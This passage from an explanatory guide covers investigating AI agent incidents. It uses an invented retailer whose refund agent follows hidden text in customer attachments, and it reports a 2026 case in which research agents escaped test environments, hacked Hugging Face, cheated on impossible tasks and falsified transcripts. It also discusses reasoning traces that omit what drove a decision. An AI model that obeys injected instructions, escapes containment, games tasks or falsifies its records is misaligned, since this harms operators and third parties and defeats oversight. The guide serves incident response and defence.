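The refund case is much milder. The agent pays about 4.5 bad refunds a day, so at an assumed average of €120 each, the retailer loses about €540 a day, or €23 an hour. At that rate, the retailer can afford to spend an hour preserving evidence. But losses could rise quickly if a customer published the trick, which is one reason to limit payments before copying anything.

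A hospital whose triage software is scoring patients too low can't use the figure of €23 an hour as a guide. It should immediately tell nurses to stop relying on the scores and assess patients themselves. It may not have to switch the software off, because it can hide the scores and keep the software running in the background, where it does no harm and adds to the evidence.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous if staff no longer have a workable alternative. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for each system before an incident, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

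A severity score can help with this decision if it measures the right harms. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP, a software security organisation, that scores an incident from 1 to 4 in five categories and uses the highest as the overall score, so that low scores elsewhere don't hide one severe effect. The categories cover performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and repair effort. None covers injury to people, so a hospital would have to add a category for it.

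Some ways of stopping a system preserve more evidence than others. Pausing a virtual machine, for example, can keep the contents of its memory. Whoever stops the system should write down the time, the method and what evidence they expect to lose, because an investigator may otherwise mistake an emergency measure for a cover-up.

### Article 73(6) of the AI Act

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

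The paragraph requires the provider to tell the authorities first, but the provider does not have to wait for their permission. It also refers to investigations, so a vendor that switches off its triage software purely to protect patients is probably not in breach. The European Commission interpreted the rule more broadly in its September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. Under the draft, providers would have to give notice of any change that could hamper the assessment or the authorities' own measures, which seems to include a hurried repair.

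The draft gives a non-exhaustive list of three factors for deciding whether a change counts as an alteration. The last column applies these factors to the invented triage case, in which the software missed a patient who scored 0.27.

| Factor | The Commission's examples | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects a component directly involved in the incident | Software updates, hardware replacements, configuration changes | Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 |
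| It affects the availability of data that investigators need | Overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools | Switching off the logging service along with the software |
| It affects their ability to reconstruct the sequence of events | Modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms | Replacing a missing heart rate in the log with the figure from the patient's chart |

The rule applies to a deployer that is also the system's provider, for example because it built the tool itself. It can also apply to any other deployer that has identified a serious incident and cannot contact the provider, because the provider's obligations then pass to the deployer, with any necessary adjustments. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A hospital that writes to its vendor on Saturday morning and gets no reply could therefore have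 to follow the rule from Sunday morning. Until then, it would be wise to change the software only as far as patients' safety requires.

If the triage software is also a medical device, the AI Act's duty to notify covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so the rule may matter less for it. The deployer's duties have not started yet. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the retailer can still follow the principle by informing investigators before it changes anything.

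### The October 2026 guidance and SP 800-61r3

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In response, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but states that the practices may also apply to deployers of such agents. NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

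The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The "respond" stage covers collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, as well as mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. The agencies therefore treat handling evidence as part of the response, rather than a task for after the shutdown. In the "recover" stage, organisations verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.

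Several of the preparatory practices also affect what evidence a deployer will have. The agencies recommend routing an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can provide a record outside the agent's control. They also recommend mapping the places where an agent could persist or communicate without authorisation. A deployer can use this map in step 2 as a list of places to copy.

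The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, where the organisation discards an agent's workspace after each task. This prevents the agent from carrying anything over to the next task, but it can also destroy temporary files that an investigator would want. A deployer that adopts this practice should send logs outside the workspace as the agent works, and be able to keep a workspace when something looks wrong.

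According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for shutdown policies and for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. A retailer's clerk or on-call engineer should be able to suspend automatic refunds without a director's approval. It makes more sense to require senior approval for turning them back on.

The guidance covers "SI control incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so the refund fraud would not qualify. If the agent had started paying improper refunds without any hidden text, the incident might well qualify, since the agencies give unauthorised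 financial transactions as an example. On the morning of day 47, the retailer cannot yet tell which has happened, but it needs the same records either way.

The refund fraud fits better under SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes this 2025 revision as a profile for every organisation's incident response team. The revision builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security outcomes that already includes preserving the integrity and origin of incident data.

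The October guidance draws on SP 800-61r3 and labels many of its practices with the framework's codes, so a company can add those practices to its existing response plan. SP 800-61r3 covers cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target, while the October guidance covers control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. An event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

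NIST intends to revise SP 800-61 with AI in mind. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among future work. Until that work is done, a deployer has to agree with its suppliers on who will preserve which evidence.

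### Day 47, hour by hour

In the invented case, day 47 is Friday 17 April 2026. The retailer keeps logs for 30 days, so the logs for days 1 to 17 are already gone, and a job at 02:00 each night deletes another day's logs.

| Time | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The clerk reports a strange refund and gives the conversation number | The engineers can find the right log entries at once |
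| 09:55 | The incident lead starts a timed note and saves the current payment settings | The next step will change them |
| 10:00 | An engineer cuts the agent's limit for payments without approval from €200 to €0 | Losses stop, but the agent still answers customers and the log still records its attempts to pay |
| 10:10 | Two engineers copy open sessions, temporary files, the payment queue and the status of recent orders | These change or disappear within hours |
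| 11:00 | They save the instructions, scaffolding code, filter rules, permissions and model settings | The repair will alter some of them |
| 11:30 | The lead suspends every deletion job | Otherwise the logs for day 18 will go at 02:00 |
| 12:00 | The lead sends preservation requests to the model's supplier and the payment processor | The supplier's copies may also expire after 30 days |
| 13:00 | A member of the legal team takes custody of the copies | The engineers are about to start work on a fix |
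| 14:00 | Engineers run the suspect conversation 20 times on a copy of the agent with a dummy payment tool | The supplier could change the model at any time |
| 16:00 | They start to extend the attachment filter to the file type it had skipped | The evidence is safe and the losses have stopped |

In the 14:00 test, the agent tries to pay in 14 of the 20 runs, which gives the engineers a baseline for later tests.

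The agent normally tries to make about 2,000 payments a day. With the limit at €0, staff would have to approve each one by hand, which at two minutes each would take about 67 hours of staff time a day. If 15% of the requests include an attachment, and every bad refund found so far did too, the retailer could restore automatic payment for requests without attachments by Friday evening. That would reduce the work to about ten hours a day, but with some risk, since there may be a second trick that nobody has found.

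The engineers should also consider what else the hidden text could have made the agent do. Meghnagi and colleagues advise asking what an attacker could reach from the compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. The refund agent can look up orders, so it may have revealed other customers' details.

If the engineers use an AI model to search the stored inputs, its safety measures may stop it from processing hostile text. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest arranging access to an alternative beforehand, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment.

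### A quick fix that deletes sessions

Suppose instead that an engineer reads the clerk's report at 10:00 and adds "ignore any instructions in attachments" to the agent's standing instructions, overwriting the old text. The engineer then deletes the previous day's sessions so that the change applies to everyone. The bad refunds stop, and the team closes the case that morning.

Weeks later, when the retailer tries to recover its money, someone replays a bad conversation with the instructions on file, and the agent refuses to pay. Those instructions did not exist when the agent paid, so the replay could mislead the retailer into thinking the hidden text was harmless. If the retailer logged complete inputs, it could find the edit by comparing the instructions on file with an input from before 10:00. Without those inputs, it may never recover the original wording.

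Deleting the sessions also leaves a gap in the records. The payment system lists refunds from the day before the fix, but the sessions they came from are missing, up to the minute the engineer intervened. A customer's lawyer will naturally ask what else the engineer deleted.

### Log rotation

In another version of day 47, the lead suspends the nightly deletion job but forgets that the log server also rotates its files. Once the server holds 300 gigabytes, it deletes the oldest file to make room for a new one. The retailer normally writes 10 gigabytes a day, so the server holds 30 days of logs and is already full.

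On Friday evening an engineer turns on detailed logging to help with the investigation, which raises the log volume to 60 gigabytes a day. Each new day of logs now displaces six days of old ones. By Monday morning, two and a half days later, the server has deleted the logs for days 18 to 32, which covered about 68 of the bad refunds.

The first sign is that the oldest surviving entry dates from day 33, although the written policy and Friday's suspension order both imply that it should date from day 18. If the retailer uses a hash chain, the first remaining record also refers to an earlier record that no longer exists. Neither sign shows whether the missing entries were rotated out or deliberately deleted. The server's system log may show which happened, if it recorded each rotation and those records have not been rotated out too.

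### A supplier's model update

The retailer can follow nearly every step and still lose the chance to test the original model. Suppose the engineers skip the 14:00 test on Friday, and on Sunday the supplier updates the model without changing its name. At the highest rate of change Chauvin and colleagues found, the chance of such an update in any one week is about 4%. On Monday the engineers install the new filter, replay the suspect conversation 20 times and see no attempt to pay. They conclude that the filter works, but the updated model might not have tried to pay even without it.

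A few weeks later, someone notices that the replies to the retailer's daily test requests had changed on Sunday, the day before the new filter went in. The engineers switch the filter off on a test copy and repeat the 20 runs. The agent still never tries to pay, so Monday's result was no evidence that the filter worked. They can check separately whether the filter removes the hidden text, but if the supplier no longer offers the old model, they cannot measure how often that model would have followed the text.

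## Reconstructing what happened and why

By Friday evening the retailer has stopped the losses and knows that one attachment made a copy of the agent try to pay in 14 of 20 runs. That result does not yet explain 212 refunds over 47 days. Investigators still have to put the events in order, list the possible explanations, and find out which are consistent with the records and further tests.

### One timeline from several clocks

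A bad refund leaves entries in the agent's log, the attachment store, the order system and the payment processor, and their clocks rarely agree. Suppose the agent's log shows a payment on day 20 at 10:42:08 UTC, and the processor shows the same payment at 11:43:38. The processor records local time, which accounts for an hour of the difference, and the other 90 seconds are clock error.

The investigators can measure this error because both entries carry the same payment number. They should compare several dozen payments across the period, because clocks drift and local time can jump. In this case European clocks went forward on day 28, so from then on the processor's entries are two hours ahead of UTC. The timeline should show each original time next to the corrected one, with a margin of error. If two events are closer together than the margin, the investigators have to rely on identifiers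 to determine which came first.

Records sometimes lack times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the hacking incident at OpenAI. They looked for moments when an agent had received the real time from its surroundings, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. To test this method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times were clustered, so the test revealed little about stretches with few of them. As a further check, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions.

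### Rival explanations

After Friday's test, the hidden text is the obvious explanation, and investigators who look only for evidence to confirm it will find plenty. It is better to list the alternatives first, along with the evidence they would expect to find if each were true. The categories that Ezell and colleagues use (system, context and the agent's own errors) help complete the list.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | Where to look |
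|---|---|---|
| Hidden text led the agent to pay | The text is in the model's input for every bad refund | Complete inputs |
| A new attachment reader let the text through | Earlier attachments contained such text, but it never reached the model | Change log, old attachments |
| A model update made the agent more compliant | The agent refused the same text before a certain date | Daily test requests |
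| The agent was using an outdated refund policy | Refunds without attachments break the rules too | Policy versions, a sample of ordinary refunds |
| An employee misused the agent's account | Some payments have no matching conversation | Processor's list, agent's log |

The retailer deleted its logs for days 1 to 17, so it can check the first explanation fully for only about 135 of the 212 refunds. If four of those had no hidden text, they would need a separate explanation. Investigators should also look for conversations in which the text reached the model and the agent refused. Many refusals would mean that the text alone was not enough and that something else about the 212 mattered.

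Several explanations can be true at once. When the aim is to prevent a repeat, each factor counts as a cause if the payment would not have happened without it.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the most likely token has a 64% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and 87% at 0.5. With the same figures, it would have a chance of more than 99% at 0.2, the setting in the retailer's log. But a reply can contain hundreds of tokens, and a single different one can turn a request to look up an order into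 a request to escalate the case.

Random choice is easy to control in principle. The draws come from a formula, so the same starting number (the "seed") produces the same draws. At temperature zero there is normally no draw. Replies from hosted models can still differ, because computers round when they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 when it adds 0.004 to 1.00, and still has 1.00 after adding another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips keep more digits but do vast numbers of additions. A busy server groups requests from different customers into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip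 adds. These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and after that the replies can diverge completely. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this changing server load as the main reason why nearly all hosted models give inconsistent replies.

Factors other than batching can also make a model answer the same request differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests that ran one at a time, so the batch could not vary, and found that reusing stored work from an earlier request could still produce different answers. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. The supplier may also have changed the model itself.

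Often, though, the input looks the same but has changed. If the retailer replays a conversation from day 20 against its live systems, the agent will find that the order is already refunded, and may refuse the refund for that reason. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying the assembled input, memory, tool list and recorded tool results, because fixing the seed doesn't stop the data in live systems from changing.

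### What deterministic inference achieves

Engineers can remove the batching effect by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how this works in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In 50 trials of one prompt with varying batch sizes, the ordinary mode produced three or four different outputs. A harder test, which mixed prompts of different lengths, produced up to 18. The deterministic mode produced only one output in every test, but was about 34% slower on average.

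The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a system handling eleven requests at once lost 56% of its throughput when just one of them needed a deterministic answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, report losses of up to 74% with existing methods. Their approach processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size. In their tests, it raised throughput by between 15% and 324% over those methods and gave identical outputs.

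Zhao and colleagues promise identical results only when the model files, settings, hardware and software are all the same. A customer of a hosted model controls few of these. Even an organisation that runs its own model can reproduce the original output exactly only if it was already using a deterministic mode when the incident happened. If it switches the mode on afterwards, it gets a repeatable answer, but that answer may differ from the one the agent gave during the incident.

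A deterministic mode is still useful after an incident for comparing two versions of an input without random noise. But repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result, so investigators have to change the seed each time to estimate how often the agent fails.

### How many replays are enough

If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

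p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Replays without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Suppose the engineers install their new filter, replay the suspect conversation 50 times and see no attempt to pay. This is a large improvement on 14 in 20, but the true failure rate could still be about 6%. If fraudsters send ten such attachments a day, that would mean about four bad refunds a week.

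The same formula gives the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That number depends almost entirely on which conversations the retailer replays.

| Conversations replayed | Failure rate | Replays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any, chosen at random | 212 in 1.88 million | About 26,600 |
| Payment requests with an attachment, about 300 a day | 1.5% | About 200 |
| The conversation the clerk reported | About 70% | 3 |

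An engineer who replayed 50 random conversations would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing the problem and might have concluded that the agent was working well. With the clerk's conversation number, the retailer avoids tens of thousands of runs.

Replaying one conversation 50 times also doesn't show what would happen with other attachments. To test a filter, running ten different attachments five times each would probably be more informative than running the same one 50 times, since the filter may catch one wording and miss another.

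### Changing one factor at a time

Once the engineers can reproduce the failure, they can change one thing, leave the rest alone and count again. These results are invented:

| Change | Attempts to pay in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Hidden text replaced with harmless text of the same length | 0 |
| Previous version of the attachment reader | 0 |
| Attachment text labelled as untrusted | 9 |
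| Refund policy left out of the input | 13 |

The first two changes clearly matter. (Replacing the text is a better test than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the input.) The label's effect is harder to judge, because a gap as large as the one between 14 and 9 would turn up about one time in five even if the label made no difference. The engineers would need about 60 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

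This method can miss causes that act together or substitute for one another. If a customer put the same instruction in both the attachment and the message, removing either one might change nothing, and the engineers could wrongly rule out both. A plausible cause that seems to have no effect is worth testing again by removing it together with others.

Investigators can also use replays to estimate how likely it is that the hidden text caused a particular payment. With 0 attempts in 20 runs without the hidden text, the agent's rate of paying without it could still be as high as 14%. If the rate with the text is 70%, at least four fifths of the payments that followed such text would not have happened without it, assuming that the text never made the agent less likely to pay. Another 80 runs without the text would cost little in a dispute over a €164 refund, and if the agent attempted no payment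 in any of them, that minimum would rise to about 96%.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

If the trace for that refund mentions a damaged item, a valid receipt and an amount under the limit, but no hidden instructions, that is only weak evidence that the hidden text played no part. When the models that Chen and colleagues tested used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% or 39% of the time. At those rates, an investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that the text caused the payment should lower the estimate only to about 43% or 38%.

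Work from 2026 describes some ways a trace can fail to reflect how a model reached its decision. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer, but the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open-weight models settled on their answers in seven benchmarks. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer, but the trace continued as if the model were still working the problem out. Those models were fairly small, so larger hosted ones may behave differently.

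Training may be partly responsible. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without directly considering the content of its reasoning.

Traces are more dependable for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent may have to write out its calculation of the days since delivery, but it can accept a receipt without writing anything useful about why. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so the retailer cannot assume that a published faithfulness rate applies to its own agent.

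*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether they represent the model's decision process. The retailer can do this with the replays it has already run. If replacing the hidden text cuts the payments from 14 to 0 while the traces stay much the same, the traces left out the main cause. With an open-weight model, engineers can also edit the trace halfway through, let the model continue and see whether the action changes. Asking the model what influenced it is a poor substitute, because *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the content of a trace affected the output but models did not acknowledge this when asked.

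What appears in a trace is stronger evidence than what is missing from it. If the hidden sentence appears there word for word, it almost certainly reached the model, even if the retailer has lost the input. But only the replays can show whether the sentence caused the payment.

### Human and organisational causes

Replays can explain why the agent paid, but not why it had the authority to pay or why 47 days went by. Answering those questions means looking at working conditions, supervision and how the organisation is run, which the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues' framework draws on also covers.

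Explanations of this kind need testing too. "The clerks were too busy" is hard to disprove without figures. If clerks typically approved a refund in eight seconds, and opening the attachment takes 20 seconds, most of them cannot have looked at it. Interviews can then establish whether a target, a slow screen or habit was the reason.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement would have corrected it. Giving staff the same cases with and without the system's recommendation is a better test of this than looking for quick approvals, which may only mean that most requests were easy. The hospital can make a similar comparison once it hides its triage scores. If nurses then rate patients like the one who scored 0.27 as more urgent than they did before, the scores had probably been influencing them, though staffing or the mix of patients may also have changed.

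Ignored warnings look worse afterwards than they did at the time. If investigators find an email from day 12 in which a clerk told a manager about an odd refund, they should also count the similar emails the manager received. If 39 of the 40 that month were false alarms, the useful finding is that nobody had a way to pick out the real warning.

Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the causes of agent incidents. Here the agent could pay up to €200 without approval. Suppose a limit of €60 would have sent 180 of the 212 bad refunds to a person, along with perhaps 1,200 of each day's 2,000 requests. At two minutes each, those requests would have taken 40 hours of work a day, so the higher limit may have been reasonable. The payment tool also accepted orders whose return window had closed, which is harder to defend. A simple date check there would have stopped such payments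 whatever the model had read, and would have taken no staff time.

The incident at OpenAI also had organisational causes. Many of the research jobs shared a single credential. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and preserved its storage. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents communicating with one another, and testing resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day.

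OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its report focuses on technical lessons, and the company is reviewing its response process separately. To judge the 27 June decision fairly, an investigator would want to know what the on-call staff could see, how many similar alerts they had received and whether they had clear authority to stop the test.

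### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

Few investigations of AI incidents have published their methods in as much detail as the outside inquiry into the OpenAI case. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

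The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received the full set of the agents' messages late on the last day of the first visit. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, but no assurance that these were most of the relevant ones. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the sampled messages were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

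OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and found the likely author of six more. The new material also changed their conclusions, since they learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

A deployer can easily copy this test. The retailer could draw 100 payments from the processor's list and look for each one in the agent's log. If it finds only 60, its engineers lack records of much of what happened, however many conversations they have already read.

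Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. This used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators still thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

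Investigators who use AI to read their records can at least check whether it finds the problems they already know about. When Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Four incidents is a small test, but a search that missed any of them would have been clearly inadequate. The retailer could include a few dozen known bad refunds in its own search and check whether the AI finds them.

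The biggest gap in the inquiry was that the investigators could not rerun the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the hacking, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that tasks which were impossible to solve as intended had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but with access to the model they could have given it solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task and compared how often it tried to cheat. Deactivating the model was an understandable precaution, but supervised tests in an isolated environment might have kept most of the safety benefit and still shown whether impossible tasks led to the cheating.

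Wijk and colleagues disclose other limits. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and how well the company had investigated itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

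The access fell well short of what METR had proposed in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, in an investigation that could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of US air crash investigators. The terms of METR's inquiry at Anthropic are more generous. METR has eight weeks and can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and staff are free to share confidential information.

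## Writing the incident record, and what AI incident databases teach

By the end of the investigation, the retailer's findings are scattered across logs, replay results, interview notes and emails. An incident record summarises the main ones in a page or two, so that someone who was not involved can learn what happened, why, and whether the repair worked. Several organisations collect AI incidents in databases. Their categories are a good starting point for the record, but the public entries contain little of what an investigator needs to find a cause.

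### The main collections

The AI Incident Database is probably the best known of its kind. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors decide whether to include it and group all reports of the same event under one number. The database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026. One entry from September concerns a medical practice in Australia, where AI note-taking software reportedly wrote in a patient's record, falsely, that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

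The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies much more on automation. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on groups of articles about AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the summaries and tags. At the start of December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July.

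The two totals are not comparable. The monitor's recent hazards include a forecast that AI could make asset prices collapse and an announcement of plans to put a data centre in orbit. The monitor may also count an event twice if newspapers report it again more than four days later.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), both draw mainly on news and trade media, have editors review public submissions, and contain hundreds of incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems, so an entry doesn't have to involve harm.

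MITRE, the US research organisation that runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has a more private scheme called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can submit an incident, but according to MITRE, only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many incidents it holds. The format, described in MITRE (2024), covers the affected artefacts, system and users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. The scheme would suit the refund fraud better than a database of news stories would.

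### Shared categories and trends

The collections' main achievement is a common vocabulary. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, compared four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They found 88 possible items for a report and selected 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
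- who is reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Many of the answers come from fixed lists. Severity, for example, runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". Analysts can combine reports from different countries that use the same lists.

Shared categories also let people follow trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked how each theme's share of coverage changed. For a deployer, the databases are probably most useful before anything goes wrong. A hospital that plans to buy note-taking software can search them for earlier failures and test whether the product it is considering makes the same mistakes.

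### Why the databases rarely reveal causes

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same model of self-driving vehicle. One vehicle brakes unexpectedly on a highway, and the other misidentifies a stop sign. A taxonomy would class both as physical harm from an autonomous vehicle, although the failures probably need different repairs. Public reports often lack the technical details that would distinguish them, so editors may group them together.

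The refund case has the same problem. An agent that follows hidden text and an agent that applies an outdated refund policy both cause financial loss through a customer service system. The first needs a better filter and the second needs a new policy file, but a reader who saw only the categories could not tell which fix was needed.

Public databases depend on what journalists, courts and companies disclose. Ezell and colleagues point out that these disclosures usually exclude sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning traces and browser history. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users do not report enough incidents themselves.

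The OECD framework would not close this gap even if everyone adopted it. The system's name and version, the date of the first known occurrence and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. The framework has no specific field for logs or tool calls, although a reporter could attach them as supporting material. These choices are reasonable for a form that any member of the public can fill in. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may want further guidelines for organisations with privileged access to information about causes.

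The databases also lack a denominator, a count of how often people used the systems. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which multiplies them by 2.25 over two years. If AI use tripled over the same period, the number of reported incidents per use fell by a quarter. The OECD's monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but this may only mean that newspapers are publishing more about AI in general.

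A deployer can do better because it can count its own use. The 212 bad refunds amount to one in about 8,900 conversations, one in 440 payment requests, or one in 67 payment requests with an attachment. The last figure is the most useful for finding the fault, while the first better shows how rarely an ordinary conversation went wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests keeping a database of AI systems before incidents occur. An organisation that adds monthly usage figures to that database will have its denominators ready.

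### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about financially important events, so one might expect their filings to describe at least the larger AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they linked 307 to one of 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and reports of major events from the 12 months after each incident.

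| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

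Chincholikar and Chawla registered their plan before the final analysis. To check their search, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. A second coder agreed with 85% of the classifications in a sample of 68, but disagreed with all three in the second row. On review, one of those three moved to the first row. Companies therefore specifically identified four or five of the incidents, and made substantive disclosures of any kind about no more than seven.

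The sample is unusual because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and because an incident had to attract public attention to enter the database. The search also left out earnings calls, company websites and press releases that companies had not filed with the regulator. Many of the incidents were probably too small to require disclosure, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their results do not show that any company broke the law. Only 14 incidents involved a company purely as a deployer, and two of these appeared in filings. These numbers are too small to show whether deployers disclose more than developers.

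The incidents that did appear mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million from restructuring its self-driving car company, Cruise. A retailer that reads its competitors' filings would learn about their worst losses, but rarely about a faulty filter that its own systems might also have.

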